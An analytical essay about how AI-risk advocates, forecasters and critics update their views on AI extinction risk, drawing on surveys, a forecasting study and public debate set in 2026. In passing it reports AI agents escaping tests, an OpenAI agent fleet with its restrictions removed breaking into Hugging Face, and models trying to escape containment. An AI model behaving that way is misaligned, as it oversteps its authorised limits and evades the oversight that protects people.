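The date and the danger did not move together. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the expected date jumped forward by 12 years and the median probability of extinction stayed where it was. A year later the date moved by only five years, and the median doubled. (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the 2022 date at 2060, which makes the first jump 13 years.)

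A flat median isn't necessarily inconsistent with an earlier forecast date for powerful AI. The 2023 and 2024 surveys asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no deadline. Someone who thinks powerful AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives can expect it sooner without changing her answer. But a flat median doesn't fit well with the belief that time to prepare makes people much safer. By McAleese's rule of one percentage point a year, a date 12 years earlier should have added about 12 points to the estimated risk. Either most respondents didn't share that belief, or they had never connected the question of when powerful AI will arrive with the question of how dangerous it will be.

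The doubling of the median in 2024 also overstates the change, as researchers probably became only somewhat more worried. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few more people answer 10 or higher. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 per cent to 18.3. The earlier mean comes from 1,321 answers, as reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In 2024 the figure was 51 per cent across three wordings combined.

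People who publish AI research answered the last survey in December 2024, the month after the reports that AI had stalled. They nevertheless expected machine intelligence sooner than the previous year's respondents had, and they rated the danger slightly higher. Nobody asked them about the supposed slowdown, and many may have paid no attention to it. Still, if the news from OpenAI had discredited the warnings among them, their answers should have moved the other way.

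These surveys can't show whether any individual was consistent, because AI Impacts drew a new sample each time. For the latest one, it wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10 per cent) and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. Staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from. The answers also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098, 56 years later than for machine intelligence. That date had also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey, so the direction of the change looks much more reliable than any of the dates.

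Researchers also disagree about whether fast progress is bad. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts asked them which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Thirty-four per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Optimism covers more than avoiding extinction, since faster progress could also bring cures and wealth sooner. But anyone who chose a faster pace because they thought it would be safer should have found the talk of a stall worrying.

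### The same people, before and after

To see whether individuals update consistently, researchers have to ask the same people twice. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the full design in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts who had given AI less than a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100. The worried participants were mostly safety researchers, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others close to the field.

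Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, often with a moderator. In each call they had to summarise the other person's view before looking for events by 2030 that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

It ran in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, when AI seemed to be advancing very quickly. Still, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 per cent to 20. Six of its 11 members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that policymakers and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously. One of those three cut his estimate from 60 per cent to 30, partly for that reason.

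These three thought an impressive model had made catastrophe less likely by frightening people into action. By the same reasoning, a disappointing model that made everyone complacent should worry them, even though it also gave them more time. Three people are far too few to show how safety advocates in general think, but "fast progress raises concern" is too simple a description of even some of the most concerned people.

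The sceptics' median rose only from 0.10 per cent to 0.12 per cent, and the groups ended almost as far apart as they began. Part of the gap comes from a very strict definition of existential catastrophe, which required extinction or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about AI killing more than 60 per cent of people within five years, the worried group's median was 32 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per cent. The gap was still large, but the sceptics' estimate was about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe.

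Rosenberg and colleagues also illustrate how much an informative event might change someone's mind. A worried participant starts at 25 per cent and thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. She would drop to 6.2 per cent if it happens and rise to 29.7 per cent if it doesn't. Their sceptic starts at 1 per cent and has a 20 per cent chance of seeing something alarming. He would rise to 3.37 per cent if he sees it and drop to 0.41 per cent if he doesn't. Weighted by probability, both sets of figures average to the starting point, as the rule requires. The worried participant should therefore expect that she will probably become slightly more worried, and the sceptic that he will probably become slightly less worried, without either of them being biased.

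Progress in AI abilities mattered little to either group. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted to see AI do something dangerous. The worried participants gave more weight to whether researchers could make AI do what people intend. People who reason like this would pass the consistency test easily, because neither a stall nor a record test score would change their concern much.

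People with little concern do not always expect slow progress, either. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert and nine years earlier than the public. Yet in 2023 superforecasters had given AI much lower odds of causing extinction than experts had, though they may not have been the same superforecasters.

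### The alarm of autumn 2026

According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, people who predicted disaster had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Then OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, other companies admitted to similar incidents, and a researcher at Anthropic resigned in protest. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

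In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano's warning that month of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November, after METR's report on the speed-up at Anthropic had appeared, Christiano was talking about the next six months, and about the overthrow of the government as well as mass death. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all", and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Ajeya Cotra expected AI systems produced by such a process to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization".

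Most people in AI safety had not gone that far. Mother Jones reports that even they usually thought such extreme dangers were more likely to be a few years away than a few months. The most frightening estimates also tend to come from people with a reason to speak up. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading laboratories. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about one in two. The organisers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and acknowledged that the group wasn't representative.

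Kokotajlo passes the test on dates, since he moved his median date later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Some of the advocates Lovely interviewed were relieved to have more time, but hardly any of them gave a probability of catastrophe, so it is hard to say whether they were as relieved as they should have been.

The more surprising METR's report was, the more it could justifiably raise concern. Suppose an advocate put the risk of catastrophe by 2030 at 20 per cent and thought there was only a 4 per cent chance of a report like this one. If the report raised her estimate to 40 per cent, its absence should have lowered her estimate only to 19.2 per cent. She could be very alarmed in November without needing to relax noticeably in the months before. Members of Kokotajlo's group could make this argument, since their model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance.

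People who had confidently predicted the speed-up have less room to raise their concern when it happens. If the same advocate had thought the report 70 per cent likely, it could not raise her estimate of the risk from 20 per cent to 40, because 0.7 × 40 is 28, which is already more than her starting estimate. It could raise her estimate to at most 20 / 0.7, or about 29 per cent, and only if the report's absence would have convinced her that there was no risk.

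Urgency doesn't have to fall with slow progress as much as it rises with fast progress. If forecasts move from 2028 to 2030, a government planning in 2025 has five years instead of three, and would probably act much the same either way. If it learns in November 2026 that they have moved from 2029 to 2027, it could have only months, too little time for most new laws and nearly all treaties. An advocate could reasonably have been unmoved by the first change and alarmed by the second. But if she said in 2025 that a year or two made little difference to the likelihood of catastrophe, she should say the same when the dates move closer.

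### Whether the critics changed their minds

Mother Jones reports that some observers who had doubted the warnings "partially changed tune" in the autumn, but it doesn't name them. The best-known critics kept their positions or argued about something else. In September 2026, according to Business Today, David Sacks argued that if companies had dangerous unreleased models, they should slow down themselves rather than ask the government to intervene. He could make that argument about who should act however large or small he thought the risk was. President Trump went further and called the fears a "hoax".

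Sacks had counted the absence of a rapid takeoff as evidence against the warnings, so evidence that AI was beginning to accelerate its own development should have led him to give them at least slightly more weight, though perhaps not much more. Sriram Krishnan should have revised his view more, because he had said that the idea of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong", and faster progress casts doubt directly on that claim.

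Other critics had never relied on a slowdown. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* quotes a *Washington Post* editorial that says people who build AI have no "special knowledge" of what future machines will become or how society will adapt. (The newspaper's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI laboratory in 2025.) Thomas Claburn of The Register found the warnings "unpersuasive" because a machine takeover would require "monumental human stupidity", although he wanted executives jailed when their models do harm. Faster progress does not by itself weaken either argument. Claburn's depends on people behaving sensibly around very capable machines, so evidence of carelessness would weaken it, and that summer's misconfigured tests and escaped agents were arguably such evidence.

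The critics also had new evidence of their own, since OpenAI's finding that its progress had sped up only slightly came out shortly after METR's report. One sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that the redacted version of METR's report "is missing too much". A critic who gave METR's result little weight for that reason would need to raise his concern only slightly. But he should then say what an unredacted report would have to contain to raise it further. Otherwise he is treating fast progress the way he accuses advocates of treating slow progress.

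## Whether AI can be both overhyped and dangerous

Many critics say both that companies exaggerate what AI can do and that AI does serious damage or soon will. These claims can seem inconsistent, because if AI is too weak to matter, it ought to be too weak to be dangerous. A program that miscounts the letters in "blueberry", for example, seems unlikely to threaten civilisation.

The claims that AI is overhyped and that it is dangerous contradict each other only if they are about the same systems at the same time, and the danger requires an ability that the critic says AI lacks. Someone who thinks AI is feeble can consistently fear that a chatbot will tell a patient to take the wrong dose, because that harm comes from the chatbot failing. They can also fear that it will succeed in writing a convincing email for a fraudster, because that takes little ability. But they can't consistently fear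 that the same feeble system will outwit every government.

Critics have at least four ways to reconcile the two claims. They support different dangers, most of them far smaller than human extinction.

### Weak systems that people trust

In March 2023, two weeks after the release of GPT-4, Marcus explained in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* why he had begun to worry about AI even though his opinion of it had not improved. He still considered language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. His near-term fear was "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and connect to other software. For example, a start-up called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate practically any program. Marcus argued that power matters more than intelligence and often depends on access, so a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

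In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "AI" largely as a marketing term. Much of the harm they describe comes from managers and officials who use text generators as a cheap substitute for skilled people.

This argument supports fears of fraud, bad medical advice, misinformation and botched public services. A plateau in AI progress would do little to reduce these risks. Companies would keep connecting mediocre systems to bank accounts and hospital records, perhaps faster, since they would no longer be waiting for a better model.

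It gives much less support to a fear of extinction. Marcus cites a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, which warned that language models let criminals write phishing messages faster, more convincingly and in greater numbers. He then speculates that terrorists with such tools might help start a nuclear war or release pathogens worse than Covid-19. Many people could die, he writes, though perhaps humans would not literally be "wiped from the earth". He posted a figure of 1 per cent, but he calls it a thought experiment and says nobody knows the real probability.

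A critic who thinks that models are hopeless at science also can't count the pathogen example among the harms of weak AI, though he can count an accident in a power station whose managers trusted a bad program.

### The money and power that hype attracts

Other critics think the exaggeration itself does the damage. El Louadi's 2025 paper against the warnings, in which he also denied that AI was improving itself, relies heavily on Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation. The most dramatic lines he attributes to her are hard to trace to a published source, but she has made the argument elsewhere. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, Whittaker told Fast Company that his alarm distracted from more pressing threats. In remarks carried by Nordot, she described AI as "derivative of centralized corporate power and control" and said people should worry about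 a few profit-driven companies making decisions that affect everyone.

The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, agrees. Its report *Artificial Power* contends that AI is fundamentally about concentrating power in big technology companies, and that nobody can hold the industry to account without confronting that power.

On this view, it hardly matters whether AI works as advertised, because investors who believe the advertising supply the money to buy data centres, political influence and rival companies. By El Louadi's figures, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion while it was losing $13.5 billion a year. He attributes such valuations to the expected worth of exclusive access to billions of people's behaviour, not to the prospect of superintelligence.

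But power that rests only on hype should disappear with it. El Louadi borrows the economist David McWilliams's phrase "digital lettuce" for AI chips, which lose their value quickly, and he expects the investment boom to end in a crash. If it does, the companies will lose much of the influence he fears. The argument is stronger for power that would survive a crash, such as stores of personal data and government contracts. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, points to two reports from that September, neither of which describes work that requires AI smarter than a person. According to The Intercept, redacted contracts suggested that the leading companies were far more involved in the Pentagon's AI work than people had understood. The American Prospect reported that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development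 of AI.

Surveillance and monopoly can make life much worse without killing anyone, so this argument does not by itself support a fear of extinction. It overlaps with concerns about gradual disempowerment, but a critic who expects AI to stay weak can fear only that a company will become too powerful, not that it will stop needing employees.

### People who believe the hype

In a 2026 essay, Marcus argues that safety advocates undermined their own effort to slow AI down. By insisting that AGI was about to arrive, he says, they gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" and persuaded the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Governments then began using unreliable technology in war.

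Marcus's main example is a dispute between Dario Amodei and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon. By Marcus's account, Amodei refused to let the government use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop, because it wasn't reliable enough. Hegseth turned instead to Sam Altman, who signed what Marcus calls a weak contract full of loopholes. Marcus fears that unreliable AI could accidentally escalate a war and cause thousands or even millions of unnecessary deaths. Safety advocates warn about catastrophes of this kind, though this one would result from AI failing and would cause extinction only if the war did.

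He also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks that safety advocates treated officials like game pieces, expecting them to respond sensibly to careful arguments. In Mock's view, the advocates spent years imagining uncontrollable machines but gave too little thought to how impulsive politicians would react to hearing that AI was "the hinge of history".

The claim about cause is the weak point, and Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps" part of the reason for Hegseth's aggression. AI companies' heavy spending on promoting their products and generals' longstanding desire for anything that might give them an edge could also explain it. Amodei, who refused Hegseth's terms, is one of the people best known for warning about catastrophe. Even if Marcus is right about the consequences of the warnings, those consequences don't show that the warnings were false. Similarly, a new drug can be dangerously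 strong even if a newspaper report about it leads some readers to seek it out.

Believing the hype can also make AI companies careless. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), Newport says that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI or even whether it is possible. He thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless see themselves in a race that will decide humanity's fate, and that people in such a race care less about the damage they cause. He sees the July attack on Hugging Face as an example. By his account, OpenAI took an ordinary kind of AI agent, gave it dangerous features, removed its restrictions and ran many copies of it in a poorly contained test, all to do well on a hacking exercise. Newport compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough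 to win a navigation contest.

He expects such behaviour to cause more "cyber mayhem", not extinction. He still wants governments to intervene against the laboratories, so his policy views are close to those of some safety advocates, although he rejects their main fear.

Newport is right that OpenAI was careless, but carelessness explains only why the agents had the opportunity to break into a real company. They also needed the ability, and the language models of 2023 probably couldn't have done it, however lax the supervision. One of his readers objected that agents had escaped from tests at other companies too, including Meta, which is hard to blame on the peculiar beliefs of two laboratories. The attack therefore fits poorly with the view that the danger comes from what people believe about AI rather than from what it can do.

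### Overhyped now and dangerous later

A critic can also say that today's AI falls short of its advertising but that later AI will be dangerous. Of the four positions, this one most directly supports the fear of extinction or loss of control, because critics who hold it dispute only when the danger will arrive. Brookings took this position in 2025.

Marcus also took this position in 2023, when he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for future machines that might be even harder to control. He agreed with Hinton that it was reasonable to worry already, even though such machines were more than a year or two away. He also signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause.

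Marcus's case against early dates is a list of failures he compiled in the summer of 2025. Language models couldn't reliably tell the time, compare decimals or follow the rules of chess, and a $55 Atari 2600 console could beat a billion-dollar model at chess. They made up facts and were poor at estimating how likely their own statements were to be true. He thought it absurd to expect developers to solve all these problems within two or three years. He pointed out that Waymo's cars had been driving in Menlo Park, California, where the weather is mild, a decade earlier and still had not faced a winter in Buffalo, New York.

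That list mixes embarrassing faults with important ones. A machine could lose to an Atari at chess and still be very good at breaking into computers, so AI may become dangerous before every item is fixed. Marcus also gave a more useful test when he said that the discussion of AGI risk would become relevant only if AI could outcompete human scientists and technologists. In 2025 he saw no evidence of this except in menial work such as autocompletion for programmers. Since then Claude has reportedly helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and METR has found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. People still direct that research, and mathematics is only one science, so AI has not clearly passed his test. But it is much closer than it was, so by his own standard Marcus should now take the risk more seriously.

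His position is coherent because he attributes present and future dangers to different causes. He thinks current systems are dangerous because people trust them too much, and that exaggeration makes this worse. He expects something more powerful to arrive later, when society may not be ready.

He has been less consistent about how to treat people who worry about other risks. In 2023 he wrote that criticising others for focusing on the "wrong risks" helped nobody. He pointed out that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but doctors should still work on sepsis. In 2026 he complained that "unrealistic melodrama sucks away attention" from cybercrime, misinformation and faked pornography. He could reply that he now objects to false dates, not to the worry itself. Still, the letter he signed in 2023 warned of digital minds that nobody could control. Most readers would not have noticed that he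 expected them later than some other signatories did, so he contributed a little to any free publicity that alarm gave the industry.

### Narrow systems and 300 million jobs

Some critics do contradict themselves. El Louadi sorts AI risks into two levels, observable and speculative, and argues that governments should concentrate on the observable ones.

| Risk | Level | Evidence | How soon | How tractable | Impact so far |
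|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of jobs | Observable | Documented | Immediate | High | More than 300 million jobs at risk |
| Amplified bias | Observable | Measured | Immediate | Medium | Worse knowledge in 95% of uses of generative AI |
| Concentration of power | Observable | Quantified | Ongoing | Low | Four firms control 90% of computing power |
| Misaligned superintelligence | Speculative | Hypothetical | 5 to 10 years or more | Near zero | None observed |
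| AI that improves itself | Speculative | Unobserved | Unknown | Currently intractable | None observed |

He describes current generative models as "narrow" and thinks the investment in them is a bubble. Yet he says they put more than 300 million jobs at risk. An employer who permanently replaces a worker needs a machine that does the job at least tolerably well, so permanent job losses on this scale would be harm caused by AI that works. If the systems could do that much human work, they would not be narrow, and the investment in them would not be a bubble.

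Every way of defending the figure requires him to concede something. Narrow machines have replaced people before, as power looms replaced weavers, but a loom does one job. The 300 million jobs would span a great many occupations, and a language model that could take over all of them would deserve to be called general.

Alternatively, employers who believe the hype might dismiss people whom AI can't replace. This would be a real harm and is consistent with weak AI, but it would probably not last, because firms would have to hire again once the work went undone. "At risk" could also mean only that AI might change some part of these jobs. In that case El Louadi can keep his view that AI is narrow, but the 300 million figure would be a forecast rather than an observed harm, and he ought to treat it as cautiously as the forecasts he calls speculative.

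His treatment of the speculative risks is also odd. He allows that misaligned superintelligence could be only five to ten years away, which is alarmingly soon by the standard of Russell's asteroid. The table also has no column for how bad each outcome would be. A nuclear war between America and Russia would rank very low because it has had no impact so far.

Elsewhere in the paper he treats getting AI to do what people want as an observable and highly tractable problem. He claims that standard methods have cut catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude year after year, but cites no source. Yet he considers the same problem nearly intractable for superintelligence. Both could be true if the methods that work on today's models stop working on much more capable ones, which is what safety advocates fear.

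This doesn't weaken his complaint about concentrated power, which doesn't depend on how capable AI is. But it means a critic can't claim both that AI is unable to do people's jobs and that it will take them.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's exaggerated claims and turns them into warnings. If a salesman boasts that his product can control people's minds, a critic who warns about mind control repeats the boast. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which draws on an interview with Vinsel, applied the idea to AI.

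The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that people who promote AI and people who warn of extinction both reinforce the idea of a machine with supreme abilities. It makes this point about OpenAI, which said at its 2015 launch that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do.

Vinsel also thinks that criti-hype wastes researchers' time. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in 2024 that academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology often study whatever is new and fashionable, even when hardly anyone uses it yet and it can't be causing those harms.

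The term is useful, but it can't settle whether a warning is true. A warning is criti-hype only if its claim about the technology is exaggerated, which for AI is usually the point in dispute. It helps to ask what evidence the warning rests on. Somebody who fears AI because Altman promised superintelligence should stop if the promise was empty, but the attack on Hugging Face and tests by people outside the companies are evidence that doesn't depend on a sales pitch. El Louadi's figure of 300 million jobs may itself be criti-hype, since the promise that AI can replace staff is one of the main reasons for businesses to buy it.

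### Whether doom is a form of marketing

A harsher version of the charge is that AI companies spread the fear themselves to make their products seem powerful or to distract regulators. It became popular in May 2023, when more than 350 researchers and executives, including Hinton and Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported critics' view that AI was already doing harm by exploiting workers, using stolen data and consuming resources. Politicians on the right, including Ted Cruz and JD Vance, later used variants of the charge.

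Lovely (2024), in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, tested the conspiracy claim by collecting what technology executives had said. He reasoned that if fear of extinction served their interests, they should have been among its keenest promoters, but most dismissed it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and as early as 2014 he had tried to persuade Elon Musk to tone down his warnings. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has profited from the AI boom perhaps more than any other, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Musk was the only serving head of a very large technology company who had said outright that AI could end humanity.

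The leaders of the specialist AI companies had warned of extinction, but they became more optimistic as their companies grew. Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a 2024 essay about the coming age of AI, the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. OpenAI, Google and Meta also fought a Californian safety bill that year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies were trying to frighten legislators.

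Lovely's evidence refutes the idea of an industry-wide conspiracy, but it doesn't clear every company. A commenter on a forum copy of his essay suggested that Altman had used fear of extinction to raise money when OpenAI presented itself as a safety organisation, and had dropped it once other approaches brought in more money. Lovely largely accepted that this might have happened, though he guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015.

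The LessWrong forum essay *AI CEOs are not saying it’s dangerous just to hype their* argues that if talk of doom worked well as marketing, every AI lab would use it, but Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek don't. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because car makers don't all advertise safety either, and the one best known for it may profit precisely because the others don't. An AI company could likewise present itself as the careful maker of a frightening technology. The essay's better evidence is that many of the loudest warnings come from staff on safety teams, some of whom have resigned to speak freely.

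Concern about AI catastrophe also predates the AI companies. David Krueger told Canadian MPs, in testimony transcribed by openparliament.ca, that the notion that it was a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because researchers had been discussing these dangers for decades. He allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall telling Altman and Musk, before OpenAI existed, that founding it seemed foolish.

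By autumn 2026 the pattern that Lovely described had changed. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed slowing down, while Anthropic was courting future shareholders. It was again fair to question their motives. Huang, however, showed that executives can hype AI without raising fears about it. That autumn he declared, as he had before, that AGI had arrived.

### What a motive can show

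*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that people can use chief executives' motives to judge how far to trust them, but not to predict how a very capable machine would behave. That is mostly right, and a calculation makes it clearer.

Suppose a reader thinks a technology has a 20 per cent chance of being extremely dangerous, and its maker then issues a warning. She believes the maker would issue one 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 20 per cent of the time if it weren't. The warning should raise her estimate to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50 per cent.

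Then she learns that frightening statements attract investors, and concludes that the maker would have issued the warning 80 per cent of the time whether or not there was any danger. The warning is no longer evidence of danger, so her estimate should return to 20 per cent, not drop to zero. If she thinks the motive matters less, and that the maker would have warned 60 per cent of the time without a real danger, her estimate should be 25 per cent.

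A motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Her estimate would fall below 20 per cent only if the maker were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. This is possible, since a company with a harmless and disappointing product might be the most desperate to make it sound powerful, but somebody would have to show it.

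The same discount applies to reassurance. Huang sells chips and has an obvious interest in calm. Andrew Ng, who runs AI businesses himself, argued in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that people have incentives for doomsaying, and he is surely right, but there are incentives for optimism as well. Even the complaint that extinction distracts from present harms can serve a company. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn’t*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes it from the literary scholar Lauren Goodlad, a critic of the industry, and also from Nick Clegg, then a president at Meta, which would rather not face new laws. (The essay concludes that talk of extinction probably hasn't taken attention away from present harms.)

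In Prospect, Ball finds it odd that a resignation by Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher at Anthropic, set off a panic in September 2026, when Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking had been saying similar things for years. He blames reporters for treating people who build AI as authorities on what it will do to everyone else, and he quotes Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed". A BBC presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton told the broadcaster that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable".

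Ball has a point about expertise. An engineer may know better than anyone whether a model tried to escape from a test, but an estimate of extinction risk also depends on how governments would respond and whether people would switch the model off, and she has no special knowledge of either. Shultz, a sceptic who admits that AI's success in mathematics made him waver, adds that Coxon seems to have worked at Anthropic for only a few months and has given little hard evidence of what he saw there.

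But Ball's examples undermine his claim that the industry imposed the story. Bostrom is a philosopher and Hawking was a physicist, and neither was selling AI products. AI companies may have popularized the fear, but they didn't invent it. Ball also says the real counter-argument is about how the debate is framed, not about the probabilities. A misleading frame is a good reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real, and a person deciding whether to support a treaty needs at least a rough idea of that.

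Two Indian journalists, Samrat X and Sharma (2026), had in effect answered him two weeks earlier in *The men building AI want us to fear it*. They propose a new camp for people who think both that the AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone. They write that the two are "not mutually exclusive".

Their logic is sound, although they then rely on an apparent consensus among industry leaders and academics, the kind of authority Ball distrusts. They also quote the rest of Hinton's answer, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Anyone who agrees with them should give less weight to what chief executives say about the danger and be warier of the remedies they propose. A rule that slowed everyone down might reduce a real risk but also protect the leading companies, which is a reason to want inspectors whom the companies neither choose nor pay.

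### Officials who want to win the race

Critics in government face the same test. Krishnan and Sacks both dismissed the warnings after GPT-5. In January 2026, Sacks warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos that a "fit of pessimism" and 1,200 different state laws could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). He cited a survey in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI was more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

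An official can consistently doubt that AI will become superintelligent and want American companies to sell the most of it, for the same reasons that countries compete over cars and microchips. But if losing that competition would only mean lower exports and fewer jobs, a safety law that delayed AI development by a few months should be judged by its costs and benefits, as a safety law for cars would be.

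An official who says America must win the AI race almost regardless of the consequences has to believe that AI will give the winner an extraordinary advantage. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, does believe this, and told a Harvard audience in 2024 that a lead of even a few months could bring a "very, very profound advantage". He also accepts that AI could harm or kill a very large number of people, so his two views are consistent. He has been less consistent about who is ahead, moving within about six months from saying America led China by two or three years to saying it was falling behind. An official who cites the same extraordinary advantage to argue against regulation can't consistently dismiss the risk of catastrophe by calling AI an ordinary technology.

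Another problem for Sacks is that if the leading AI companies keep overtaking one another, as he had argued, a Chinese company that moved ahead would soon be overtaken too. Being a few months behind would then be a setback rather than a defeat. He could answer that early sales bring lasting customers, but that is still the ordinary kind of race.

### Advocates who gain time without a slowdown

In 2025 Jeffrey Ladish welcomed the extra time, while Yoshua Bengio said that AI progress was on trend. An advocate might well want to agree with both, but she would then seem to be welcoming a delay that she says never happened.

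She can agree with both if she had expected progress to speed up. Suppose she thought that AI would become dangerous 42 points above its present level on Epoch's index, and that the best models would improve by 21 points a year. She expected danger in two years. If the models keep improving by 14 points a year, as before, she has three years. That is a year more than she forecast, although progress hasn't slowed. *AI 2027* is a similar case, since it predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, even though the index kept climbing.

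She would then have to admit that her forecast had been too aggressive, which is less comfortable than saying that the critics misread the charts. An advocate who had always expected 14 points a year gained no time when AI improved by 14, so she had no reason for relief.
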